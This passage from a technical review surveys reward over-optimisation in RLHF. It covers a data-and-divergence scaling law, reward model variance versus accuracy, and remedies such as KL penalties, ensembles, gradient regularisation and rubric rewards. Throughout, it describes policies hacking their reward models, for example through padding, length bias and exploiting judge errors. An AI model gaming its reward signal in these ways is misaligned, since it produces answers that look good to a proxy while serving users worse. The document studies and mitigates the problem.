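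### A law for data and divergence together

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues proposed the missing law, which they derived from a simple selection problem. Imagine a large collection of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p, so p measures how far comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The developer has labels for M pairs of answers, chosen before anyone knows the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy picks a relevant answer without knowing the rewards, so it earns the average. The trained policy can use all the labels, but may diverge from the starting policy by at most K nats on average. Its gain can't exceed

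σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

The part with K is the divergence ceiling, σ√(2K), from the section on measuring over-optimisation. The part with M comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels carry no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside the comparisons earns only the average. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best relevant answer among those compared, or an average one if all of those are below average. Call the lead of that choice over the average Z. For any positive number t,

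e^(t E[Z]) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) e^(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which here means that the exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all of them. There are at most 2M answers, each relevant with probability p, and e^(t²σ²/2) is the average of e^(tX) when X is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

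E[Z] ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side has the same form as the earlier divergence bound, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

In this argument, the ceiling depends only on how many answers the labellers have read, so it would be the same even if they reported the exact gold reward of each one.

For p = 0.01, the ceilings are as follows, provided K is large enough not to bind.

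| Comparisons, M | Ceiling on the gain | Divergence needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |

A thousand times as much data less than doubles the ceiling. At a dollar a label, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million costs $900,000 and raises the ceiling by about half a standard deviation. Based on the last column, the paper advises letting the divergence budget, K, grow in line with ln(pM), so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Nobody knows p for a real assistant, so the numbers are illustrative.

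To show that a policy can get near the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks those answers completely. With noisy labels, they rank each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. As M and K grow, the gain approaches at least σ√(2 min(K, ln(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. A million comparisons rank about 1,414 answers. When p is 0.01, about 14 of these are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of 14 is about 1.7σ above average. The most that a million comparisons can achieve in this model is therefore between 1.7σ and 4.5σ.

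The model also leaves out the decline in quality that makes over-optimisation harmful. The proof uses a calibrated proxy, which scores each answer at its expected gold reward given all the labels. Answers that score 2 are worth 2 on average, however strongly the policy selects for high scores. Once the data are exhausted, extra divergence brings no further gain, but it does no harm either. The paper sensibly warns that too large a budget risks over-optimisation, but this risk does not follow from the theorem. It arises because real reward models are often badly calibrated on the answers they score highest.

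### How well the law fits

The team tested the law with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller proxies described earlier. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each, giving 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. On 128 new prompts, they found the peak gold reward under best-of-n and under an approximation to the ideal KL-penalised policy. They made this approximation by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

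For each setting they fitted a + b f(M) to the peaks, trying four choices of f. These are some of the resulting values of R², the share of variation the curve explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
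| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, and about a third of them contradicted the gold model's ranking.

These results rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. For the smallest proxy, neither was significantly better, and log M fitted the noisy labels slightly more closely. With exact labels and the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M). The two are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) deviates from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its range. The difference barely matters to a developer, since each tenfold increase in data gives the same gain as the last under log M and a slightly smaller one under √(log M).

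Because a and b were free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve but not its predicted height or the advice about K. The labels were synthetic, and reweighting samples from the starting model can't produce the unfamiliar answers that a long reinforcement learning run might find. The experiment also can't show whether it is better to collect 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts or on 100,000.

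### Which comparisons are worth adding?

The law makes no distinction between comparisons, but results from the large datasets of 2025 suggest that the source and quality of comparisons matter a great deal. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, as free preference labels. They trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs. With more data, every model got steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers. On questions with a known answer, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout, while the smallest failed to generalise to any of the six tests. More data didn't help models of any size predict the opinions of people or of GPT-4.

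Style is part of the explanation. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They picked the winning forum answer 82% of the time when it was the longer of the two, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. With more training, accuracy stayed roughly level when the winner was longer and rose slowly when it was shorter, so much of the later data taught the models exceptions to "longer is better". Evaluators who like long answers won't reward this improvement, but it should make the reward model harder to exploit.

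Training on forum votes first can also make a small set of purpose-made comparisons more effective. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 7,000 comparisons picked the best of 64 answers, the Arena-Hard score was 65.9. Training the reward model on a different set of 800,000 comparisons instead gave 72.4. Training it on forum votes before the 7,000 comparisons gave 70.3, which closes two thirds of the gap.

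Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. Their selection worked in two stages:

1. Annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar pairs with the human verdicts as examples, concentrating on the kinds of pair that the current reward model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.
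2. For the remaining millions, the team kept a pair or sent it for relabelling according to whether its label agreed with the reward models from the first stage.

In an early version of the collection, which had 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting reward model, but adding checked pairs helped throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of that version, had a higher average score across six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

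Human checking produced most of the improvement. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. The gain also depended on how the annotators worked. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure, with guidelines and tools, added 3.2. A developer with a fixed labelling budget may therefore do better to spend more on each comparison than to buy more comparisons.

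Much current research on reward models still uses far smaller datasets. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes training models of up to 72 billion parameters on 130,000 public comparisons. *RightDiff* (November 2026) uses data from four public sources, including a set of 80,000 pairs that Skywork released.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better assistant?

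The Skywork gains are in benchmark accuracy, the share of cases in which a reward model prefers the right answer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness.

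The evidence for this finding is limited. Chen and colleagues evaluated the policies with three other reward models, whose accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) were barely higher than those of the best reward models under test (69%, 77% and 70%). They used a single dataset with 3,853 training examples. They suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

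In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a better-supported reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart it scores them. If a policy writes two answers equally often, scores of 1 and 0 produce an update 100 times as large as scores of 0.51 and 0.50, although both pairs rank the answers correctly. Multiplying every score by 100 would fix that case, but it wouldn't help with a reward model whose large differences all fall among answers that the policy almost never writes.

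The relevant quantity is the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. (The theorem concerns the ordinary objective. GRPO's division by the standard deviation should offset some of the effect, at the cost of amplifying noise.)

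The main experiment used a public reward model as the gold standard and a 2.8-billion-parameter model as the policy. The researchers varied how many of the training comparisons came from the policy's own answers. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model that kept the gold ranking but moved the scores closer together. These are four of the six reward models, after rescaling.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
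|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Gold reward rose much more slowly with the reward model that ranked answers perfectly than with less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately handicapped model. In the first two passes, training on one proxy raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself.

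This advantage is temporary, because with an imperfect proxy, gold reward levels off sooner and may then fall. Accuracy therefore matters more in longer runs. In another test of four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but it did not bring the largest gains in gold reward.

### What a benchmark can predict

Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Benchmark scores should therefore predict results better for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that they do. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished requests from real users. On most of its tests the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing earns 25%. One test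 uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that scores differ less among right answers than between right and wrong ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the weakest gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's score from 54.1 to roughly the 60.3 that DPO had achieved with the same preference data. Once a reward model reached a decent minimum, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the PPO results.

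Compatibility between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, even if it was one of the top scorers. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used for PPO. One possible reason, based on Razin and colleagues' theory, is that a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's answers but nearly identical scores to another's. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own starting model with a high-scoring reward model's recipe rather than download the finished reward model.

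Other studies agree that general benchmarks are poor predictors of reinforcement learning results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with training results. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 also correlated negatively with the improvement from training, while accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement considerably better. Testing a reward model on a few hundred new comparisons of the policy's answers to its training prompts may therefore be more informative than checking its leaderboard rank.

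A reward model that scores well before training can still lead to a bad run. *R-Align* (2026) describes two language models that judged answers with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same settings. One policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so only the periodic tests of the policy revealed the collapse.

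## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

The oldest remedy for over-optimisation keeps the policy near its starting point, either by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward or by stopping training early. Most newer remedies try to make the reward model's score more reliable, so the policy can safely move further. Several have raised gold reward in small experiments, but developers still need to check the answers independently.

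### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty achieves anything that early stopping does not. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β. A larger β made gold reward level off sooner, but at any given divergence from the reference policy, gold reward was the same as without a penalty.

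The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores, so the team left it out of their other experiments. They caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also couldn't explain why PPO's clip, which limits each update but not the total distance moved, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the penalty.

Lambert argues instead that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence, though training may need more steps to reach it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. Stopping the weaker-penalty run earlier might have had the same effect, so this result doesn't settle the disagreement.

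A penalty may also be too weak to keep the policy from going past the point where gold reward peaks. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to measure gold reward. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.01, gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats and then fell. With β at 0.001, gold reward collapsed.

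The penalty adds a moderate amount of computation. In the earlier 8-billion-parameter example, the reference policy accounts for 2N of the 12N operations per token in a run without a critic. The reference policy also occupies 16 gigabytes of memory, unless the run uses low-rank adapters. Early stopping saves computation but requires repeated checks of the answers. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes warning signs that take less work to check, such as a sharp fall in the size of the policy's final-layer hidden states (the numbers the network computes just before it predicts a token). A developer would still need some independent judgements to decide when such a signal should stop a run.

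### Other ways to constrain the policy

A KL limit doesn't account for which answers the reward model can score reliably. The reward model's training data may cover some answers far from the starting policy well and some nearby ones badly. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) instead models which answers the data support and steers the policy away from the rest. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, BSPO avoided over-optimisation at divergences where KL-penalised runs had already failed, so gold reward doesn't always depend on divergence alone.

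Other teams' results with BSPO are mixed. Ono and colleagues tried it on six combinations of policy and task. It had the best result of any method on one but did worse than ordinary GRPO on two, and each training step took 25% to 32% longer.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose replacing the penalty altogether. They argue that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the proxy, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. If true quality varies more smoothly, such a peak is probably an error. Their method maximises

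J − γ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the correction. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the reward.

To estimate the correction, the team computes the gradient at the current weights and again at weights shifted slightly along that gradient. The method needs no reference policy, but it roughly doubles the computation for each update. In the *RollPacker* timings, where updates took 22% of each step, it would lengthen the step by about a fifth.

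One experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answers. As the model began to exploit the judge, the gradient grew sharply and true reward collapsed. Regularising the gradient prevented this. With a learned reward model, gradient regularisation also achieved a higher GPT-judged win rate than a KL penalty.

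The team found a related benefit in resetting the reference policy during training, which led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. But their theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text is made of discrete tokens, and it doesn't rule out flat regions where the reward model is wrong. A bias towards long answers may be an error of this kind, because padding can raise the score gradually.

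### Fresh labels in repeated rounds

Bai and colleagues retrained their reward model and policy about once a week on new human comparisons, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. Wolf and colleagues explain that the aim was to correct reward models that were unreliable at high scores, where they had little training data. An improved policy produces more high-scoring answers for people to compare.

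Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d, the square root of its KL divergence, in k equal rounds. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R(d) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

Compared with a single round, the gain is larger by b d ln k. The slope of the new curve is a − b ln d + b ln k − b, which is zero at

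d = k exp(a/b − 1).

The best distance is therefore k times the best distance for one round. Putting it back into the formula gives a peak gain of b times that distance, which is also k times as large as for one round. These are the results for the earlier illustrative values, a = 0.6 and b = 0.25.

| Rounds, k | Best d | KL divergence (nats) | Peak gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 16.4 | 1.01 |
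| 2 | 8.11 | 66 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 263 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 40.6 | 1,640 | 10.1 |

This growth can't continue, because answer quality has an upper limit. The formula also fails for very short rounds, because its slope is infinite at the start of the curve. If gold rewards are normally distributed, optimising against even a perfect reward model can't gain more than √2 × d, the ceiling derived earlier. With these values of a and b, the formula exceeds that ceiling once each round covers less than about 0.0385, as it would if the original distance of 4.06 were split into 106 rounds.

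The calculation also assumes that distances add up from round to round and that a and b stay the same. Each new reward model must therefore be as reliable on the latest policy's answers as the first was on the original policy's, which requires new labels. At 90,000 comparisons a round, the number in the 2022 experiment, four rounds would cost at least $360,000 with human labels at a dollar each, or under $3,600 with AI labels at less than a cent each. Ordinary noise in the reward model also affects a, and repeated rounds don't remove the loss it causes.

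Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of training in 2025, using 1,000 prompts per round and a synthetic gold model. With most methods, improvements shrank after the third round. Training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. It also requires more training, because the four reward models train on 1, 2, 3 and 4 rounds of data, for a total of 10 rounds' worth instead of 4.

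Restarting the policy from the SFT model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the best number of rounds could differ for a modern assistant.

Developers can reduce the labelling cost by using AI judges or the policy's own judgements. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and evaluator that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts, and conclude that the process still needs outside preference data. Ono and colleagues describe another approach, which gives more weight to the existing comparisons that best represent the current policy's answers. It needs no new labels, but it can't supply information about kinds of answer that nobody has compared.

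### Several reward models

A policy that exploits one reward model's mistake may not score well on another. Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three reward models give an ordinary answer 1.2, 1.1 and 1.3, and a strange one 3.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.2. Using the lowest score instead puts the ordinary answer ahead, 1.1 against 0.7. Subtracting half the variance from the average also puts it ahead, 1.20 against 0.94.

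Coste and colleagues tested such methods in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), using the same kind of synthetic gold standard as Gao and colleagues. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, though Wolf and colleagues note that simple averaging brought limited improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded more cautiously in *Helping or Herding?* (2024) that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the policy could still exploit features that every member overrated. For instance, a padded answer that scores 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 beats the ordinary answer under all three rules.

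Reward models that start from the same pretrained model are likely to share such errors, because they begin with the same internal features and usually learn from the same comparisons, with the same labeller biases. Often they differ only in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The comparisons don't determine how to score unfamiliar answers, so the shared features strongly influence those scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles generalised better when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but few developers can afford several runs.

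The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If each of m reward models has an error variance of s² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

s² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ).

If the correlation ρ between the reward models' errors is 0.6, averaging three models reduces the error variance by 27%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40%. The disagreement penalty can't correct the errors that all the models share, because shared errors cause no disagreement.

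Using three 8-billion-parameter reward models instead of one would raise the computation in a GRPO run from 12N to 16N operations per token and add 32 gigabytes of memory. Averaging the models' weights avoids both increases, because the developer runs only the combined model. The developer still has to train all three, and averaging works best when they share a starting point, which makes them more likely to share errors.

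Two recent comparisons, both by teams proposing rival methods, are less favourable to ensembles. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy without a KL penalty and measured the gain with a separate gold model. Gold reward peaked at 0.94 for an ensemble with averaged scores, 1.00 for one with a disagreement penalty and 1.27 for ordinary GRPO. Ono and colleagues found that a three-model ensemble did worse than GRPO on all four of their summarisation tests but better on both tests with general instructions. Their ensemble was at a disadvantage because they used smaller reward models in it to keep the total size similar.

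### Changing the score

A developer can also make high scores less valuable. One way is to put the score through the logistic function, after subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

reward = σ(r − r_reference).

Raising an answer's lead over the reference answer from 0 to 1 point adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. So the policy still learns quickly at first but gains little from extreme scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* reports that functions centred on the reference answer's score consistently produced higher win rates than uncentred ones. A function that rose slowly at first and then abruptly levelled off led to reward hacking later in training.

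A hard cap on the reward is simpler, with every answer that scores above the cap getting the same reward. In these experiments, lowering the cap had much the same effect as strengthening the KL penalty. A cap also rules out the extreme rewards in the earlier analysis of heavy-tailed errors.

These changes add almost no computation, but they don't correct errors in the ranking of answers. The logistic version keeps the ranking the same, so it would make no difference to best-of-n. GRPO can also undo much of the effect, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences that remain between answers near the reward ceiling.

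Length correction targets one known bias. A developer can estimate how much the score normally rises with length and subtract that amount. Wang and colleagues report that explicit corrections often work better than general methods for making reward models robust. But people sometimes have good reason to prefer a longer answer, as earlier sections described.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to weaken such biases without naming them. Their reward model describes an answer with feature strengths θ_1, θ_2 and so on, and computes the score as

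r = Σ θ_k Φ_k,

where the Φ_k are weights shared by all answers. Neither strengths nor weights can be negative, and the model represents both as probability distributions to allow for uncertainty. Training pushes most of them towards zero, which should remove features that predict preferences unreliably. Because nothing can subtract from the score, a fault can lower it only by weakening some positive feature.

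The team tested a 2-billion-parameter version on comparisons whose worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted. Its scores had a correlation of 0.123 with answer length, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, the new model did as well with 1,000 training comparisons as the ordinary one with 20,000, so it might also reduce labelling costs.

The evidence from trained policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with PPO and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks, but the gains on the individual benchmarks average only 7.5 and 0.2 points. A 39-point gain on one trivia test accounts for 4.9 of the 7.5 points.

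Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time and the original's 31%, with 18% ties. This shows that the training helped, but not that it helped more than an ordinary reward model would have.

### Reading the policy's hidden states

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates the reward model throughout training without collecting new labels. The reward model receives the policy's final-layer hidden states as well as the text of each answer. After each policy update, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one. It changes only the scoring layer and a small module that processes the hidden states, so it needs little extra compute.

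The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy with leave-one-out REINFORCE and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% |
| Updates, random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% |

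Updating the scoring layer alone produced 2.6 points of the 6.1-point gain. The hidden states helped only when the reward model was trained to use them. R2M also raised the win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 21.9% to 24.8%, and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model from 75.3% to 81.6%.

R2M's weakness is that the reward model supplies its own training labels. If it wrongly prefers padded answers, the updates could strengthen that preference. In the 8-billion-parameter run, however, answers were shorter with R2M, with an average length of 2,011 compared with 2,186 without it. R2M also moved the policy further from the reference. The benchmark gains suggest that the extra movement was useful, but they don't show how long R2M can delay a fall in quality.

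### Discounting scores that may be wrong

Another group of methods leaves the reward model unchanged and gives less weight to uncertain scores. Adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO) estimates uncertainty from the reward model's final-layer features, so it needs only one reward model. But it also needs that model's training data, which developers who download a reward model may not have.

Ono and colleagues focus on the sign of each answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. They ask how much the reward model's scoring layer would have to change to reverse that sign. A reward model usually computes its score by multiplying a list of features, h, by a list of weights, w. Answer j's advantage is therefore w · (h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the average of h over the group. If the weights change by a vector of length τ, the advantage changes by at most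 τ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of change it guards against.

Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5, so training discourages an answer that it would otherwise have reinforced. The team sets ε separately for each batch so that the advantages of a chosen share of answers, such as 40%, change sign.

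Their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard for the two smallest summarisation policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger policies. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries or reference answers.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
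|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Sign robustness | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Sign robustness came first in five of the six columns. It helped the smallest policy most and made little difference to the 3-billion-parameter summariser. On general instructions, ordinary GRPO made both policies worse than SFT, while sign robustness improved the smaller one by 10.8 points and the larger by 2.9. The larger policy's results varied by about 3 points between random seeds.

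The method adds almost no time to a training step, whereas AdvPO adds 45% to 53%. It doesn't replace the KL penalty, because gold reward still collapsed when β was 0.001. It can't detect an error that the reward model would make with any similar set of weights. The team chose every method's settings by gold win rate, which a developer could only do by paying for an independent check.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet also allow for errors in the scores, but measure the harm as *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy the developer could have chosen knowing the true scores. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the scores may be wrong by 1 point in total. Standard robust optimisation chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward. In the worst case, the answer the policy gives most often is overrated by the full point, so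 the chosen policy splits its probability evenly between the top two answers.

Minimising worst-case regret instead means choosing the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. If the second answer were really worth 2.5, this policy would average 2.125, a regret of 0.375. The regret is the same if the top answer is really worth 3. The worst-case regret is 0.75 for an even split and 0.5 for always choosing the top answer. Minimising regret therefore allows for errors in the reward model while still using its ranking.

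A language model has too many possible answers for this exact calculation, so the practical version adds an estimated bonus to each sampled answer's score. It also assumes larger errors as the policy diverges. In the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment, gold reward peaked at 0.79 with standard robust optimisation, 1.20 with PPO, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.43 with this method. It adds negligible computation, but training still has to be stopped early. The team also used a stronger reward model to set the initial error allowance and tune the settings.

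### Costs and remaining problems

Almost all the direct evidence that these remedies reduce over-optimisation comes from experiments that used policies of 3 billion parameters or fewer and a reward model or language model in place of human judges. R2M and the Bayesian reward model were tested at 8 billion parameters, but mainly on benchmarks.

| Remedy | Added cost | Main result | Remaining problem |
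|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | One pass through the reference policy per answer | Acted like early stopping | May not raise gold reward at a given divergence |
| Early stopping | Repeated independent checks | Avoids the later decline | Doesn't raise the peak |
| Gradient regularisation | About twice the cost of each update | Prevented a collapse with a 0.5B policy | Gradual errors such as length bias |
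| Repeated rounds | New labels and reward models | Less over-optimisation over four rounds | Smaller gains after three rounds |
| Ensembles | Extra reward models | Helped in 2024, often trailed GRPO in 2026 | Errors that all members share |
| BSPO | 25–32% longer steps | Better than GRPO in four of six tests | Large losses in the other two |
| Bounded rewards | Almost none | Higher win rates | Ranking errors remain |
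| Bayesian non-negative model | New reward model and one more setting to tune | Much weaker link between score and length | Uneven gains in trained policies |
| R2M | Small updates at every step | Up to 6.1 points on AlpacaEval | Labels its own training data |
| AdvPO | 45–53% longer steps | Better than GRPO in five of six tests | Needs the reward model's training data |
| Sign robustness | Almost none | Best in five of six tests | Still needs a KL penalty |
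| Robust regret | Almost none | Peak gold reward of 1.43 against 1.27 | Gold reward can still fall after the peak |

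## Do written rubrics and AI judges avoid the problem?

Most remedies so far keep a learned reward model and limit the damage from its errors. Developers can instead replace its score with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model uses to check each answer. Rubric rewards are now a standard way to train on open-ended tasks such as giving medical advice. They make errors easier to find, but policies over-optimise them too.

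### Why developers turned to rubrics

A learned reward model gives no reasons for its scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that these models learn superficial preferences for length or formatting and need large numbers of comparisons. A verifiable reward avoids both problems but works only when the correct answer is known. A language model can rate any answer out of ten, but the criteria are then left to the model. A rubric specifies them in advance for each prompt.

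Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others. Policies trained on simple ratings out of ten scored 23.9%. Those trained with rubrics written by a language model scored 32.0%, or 35.9% if that model had seen a reference answer. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favour policies trained with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers, the relative gain from rubrics over simple ratings was at most 7%.

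*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the same 72-billion-parameter judge chose training pairs for DPO with and without a checklist. The policy's score on InFoBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, rose from 78.1 to 84.1 with the checklist and fell to 76.1 without it. A leading reward model raised the score to 82.0 and beat the checklist by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong.

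### Computing a rubric reward

If criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

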